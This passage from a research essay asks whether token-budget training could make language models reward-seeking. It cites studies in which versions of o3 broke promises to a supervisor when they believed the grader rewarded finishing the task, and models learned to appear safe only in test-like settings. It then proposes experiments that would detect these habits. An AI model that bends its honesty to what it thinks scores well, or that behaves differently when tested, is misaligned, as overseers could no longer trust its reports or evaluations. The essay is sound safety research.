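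A trait doesn't need its own reward to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a simple policy in which reward depended only on the quality of an action. A separate trait became more common when it tended to accompany high-quality actions and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones. The paper tracks this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

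$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}.$$

Here $\bar z$ is how common the trait is, $w$ is the success of an attempt and $\bar w$ is the average success. Suppose half of an agent's attempts succeed, and it reasons about its grader in 30% of the successes and 10% of the failures, or 20% overall. The covariance is 0.05, so if training simply copied the successful attempts, the rate would rise by 0.05/0.5, or 10 percentage points, from 20% to 30%. If the agent reasoned about its grader equally often in successes and failures, the rate wouldn't change.

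In this simple policy, training can't select a trait that never appears, which would be reassuring if budget training never prompted a model to think about graders. But a neural network uses the same parameters for many behaviours, so strengthening one could also strengthen a related one that hasn't appeared yet. The opposing case depends heavily on this effect.

### Models that side with their grader

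Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They call this *reward-seeking*. Ordinary tests can't detect it, because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developer behave identically when the two want the same thing. The study therefore set them against each other:

1. A language model wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing code while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite.
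2. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the tested model on this set, and another on a set with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared whose preference each one followed.

Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may recognize that as a test. The opposing preferences also matter, because a model told only that graders like a certain style might adopt it on the assumption that users like it too.

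The main results come from versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. One task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to get the work done. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
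|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. So the larger change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which led a model that usually broke its promise to keep it. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would score well.

The tendency to side with the grader also rose over the run on 14 coding tests with neutral choices of style, though the increase varied by test. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, which makes it less likely that the later versions had just become more responsive to documents in general.

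The effect seen in o3 may not be a general result of reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it. Differences in the models or in how much training they had might explain the conflicting results.

Neither this work nor Apollo Research's framework is about token budgets. The o3 results show that a model can increasingly use its beliefs about grading during reinforcement learning, but they can't show whether learning to follow a countdown contributes to this increase.

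Other research shows that both good and bad trained habits can spread. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models could learn to appear safe only in test-like situations, sometimes with no loss in their normal scores, and that some of the shortcuts it studied spread through further training. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations, and results improved on most of the more than 50 alignment benchmarks. Which habits spread may depend on what the training rewards, so rewarding honest reports of unfinished work could have a different effect from only penalizing models for exceeding their token budget.

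### Is the skill confined to one kind of task?

If pacing stays tied to the tasks where a model learned it, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to graders. The evidence so far leans this way. In *BAGEN*, trained cost estimates transferred poorly between tasks. The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained coped with some unfamiliar apps, but each had learned to handle only one resource.

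A simple first experiment would train a model on token budgets alone, then give it unfamiliar tasks with limits on money, time or tool calls. Comparing it with a model trained on the same tasks without a budget penalty would show how much of any improvement came from the budgets. If the skill doesn't carry over to other resources, it probably doesn't extend to facts about grading either, at least in that model. If it does carry over, whether it extends to grading would still be an open question.

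### Does it extend from resources to grading?

To find out, a developer could train four copies of the same model on the same tasks, with no mention of graders in the first three:

| Copy | Extra information in its context | What earns reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Its remaining tokens | Finishing within the budget | Trains the habit in question |
| Task only | Its remaining tokens | Finishing | Shows what ordinary training does |
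| Outside resource | Fuel left in a simulated truck | Finishing without running out | Shows what following any limit does |
| Grader | What the grader prefers | Finishing in the preferred way | Checks that the test can detect the habit |

The developer would then use the opposing documents from Højmark and colleagues on each copy and compare the gaps. If the budget copy sides with its grader more than both the task-only and outside-resource copies do, learning about its own limits probably contributed. If the outside-resource copy shows the same increase, the cause is more likely a general habit of obeying constraints than self-knowledge.

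A small difference between two copies' gaps would mean little, because with 300 runs for each set of documents and rates near 50%, chance alone can move that difference by about 11 points either way. Results also vary between training runs, so each copy needs several separate training runs.

A useful follow-up would repeat the budget training with a hard limit that ends the run instead of a penalty on the score. If only the penalty makes the model side with the grader more often, the model is probably learning about scoring rather than about tokens. That result would be direct evidence about the first premise of the reassuring argument, and a developer could respond by changing the reward while keeping the countdown.

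### Do the model's aims change too?

Even a clear increase in reward-seeking wouldn't show that a model is scheming. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking and scheming as different threats, since a model that wants reward needs no further reasoning to see why it should score well. It adds that such motivations are far from certain to arise.

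Evidence of changed aims would have to come from a choice that can't help the model with its present task or score. Token budgets offer such a choice, because a model might use up spare tokens to protect its future allowance, much as government offices sometimes spend leftover money at the end of the year so that their next budget won't shrink. A developer could use fictional documents to convince one copy of an agent that low token use leads to smaller allowances in future, and another copy that future allowances are fixed. Both copies would then get an easy task with far more tokens than it needs, and the same score for finishing it however many they used.

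An agent concerned only with its task should use about the same number of tokens in both cases. One that wastes tokens to protect its future allowance is acting on something beyond the episode, although it might only be imitating what it has read about offices. The developer should run the test before and after budget training. If the waste appears only after budget training, and not after the same training without a budget penalty, that would be real evidence against the third premise.
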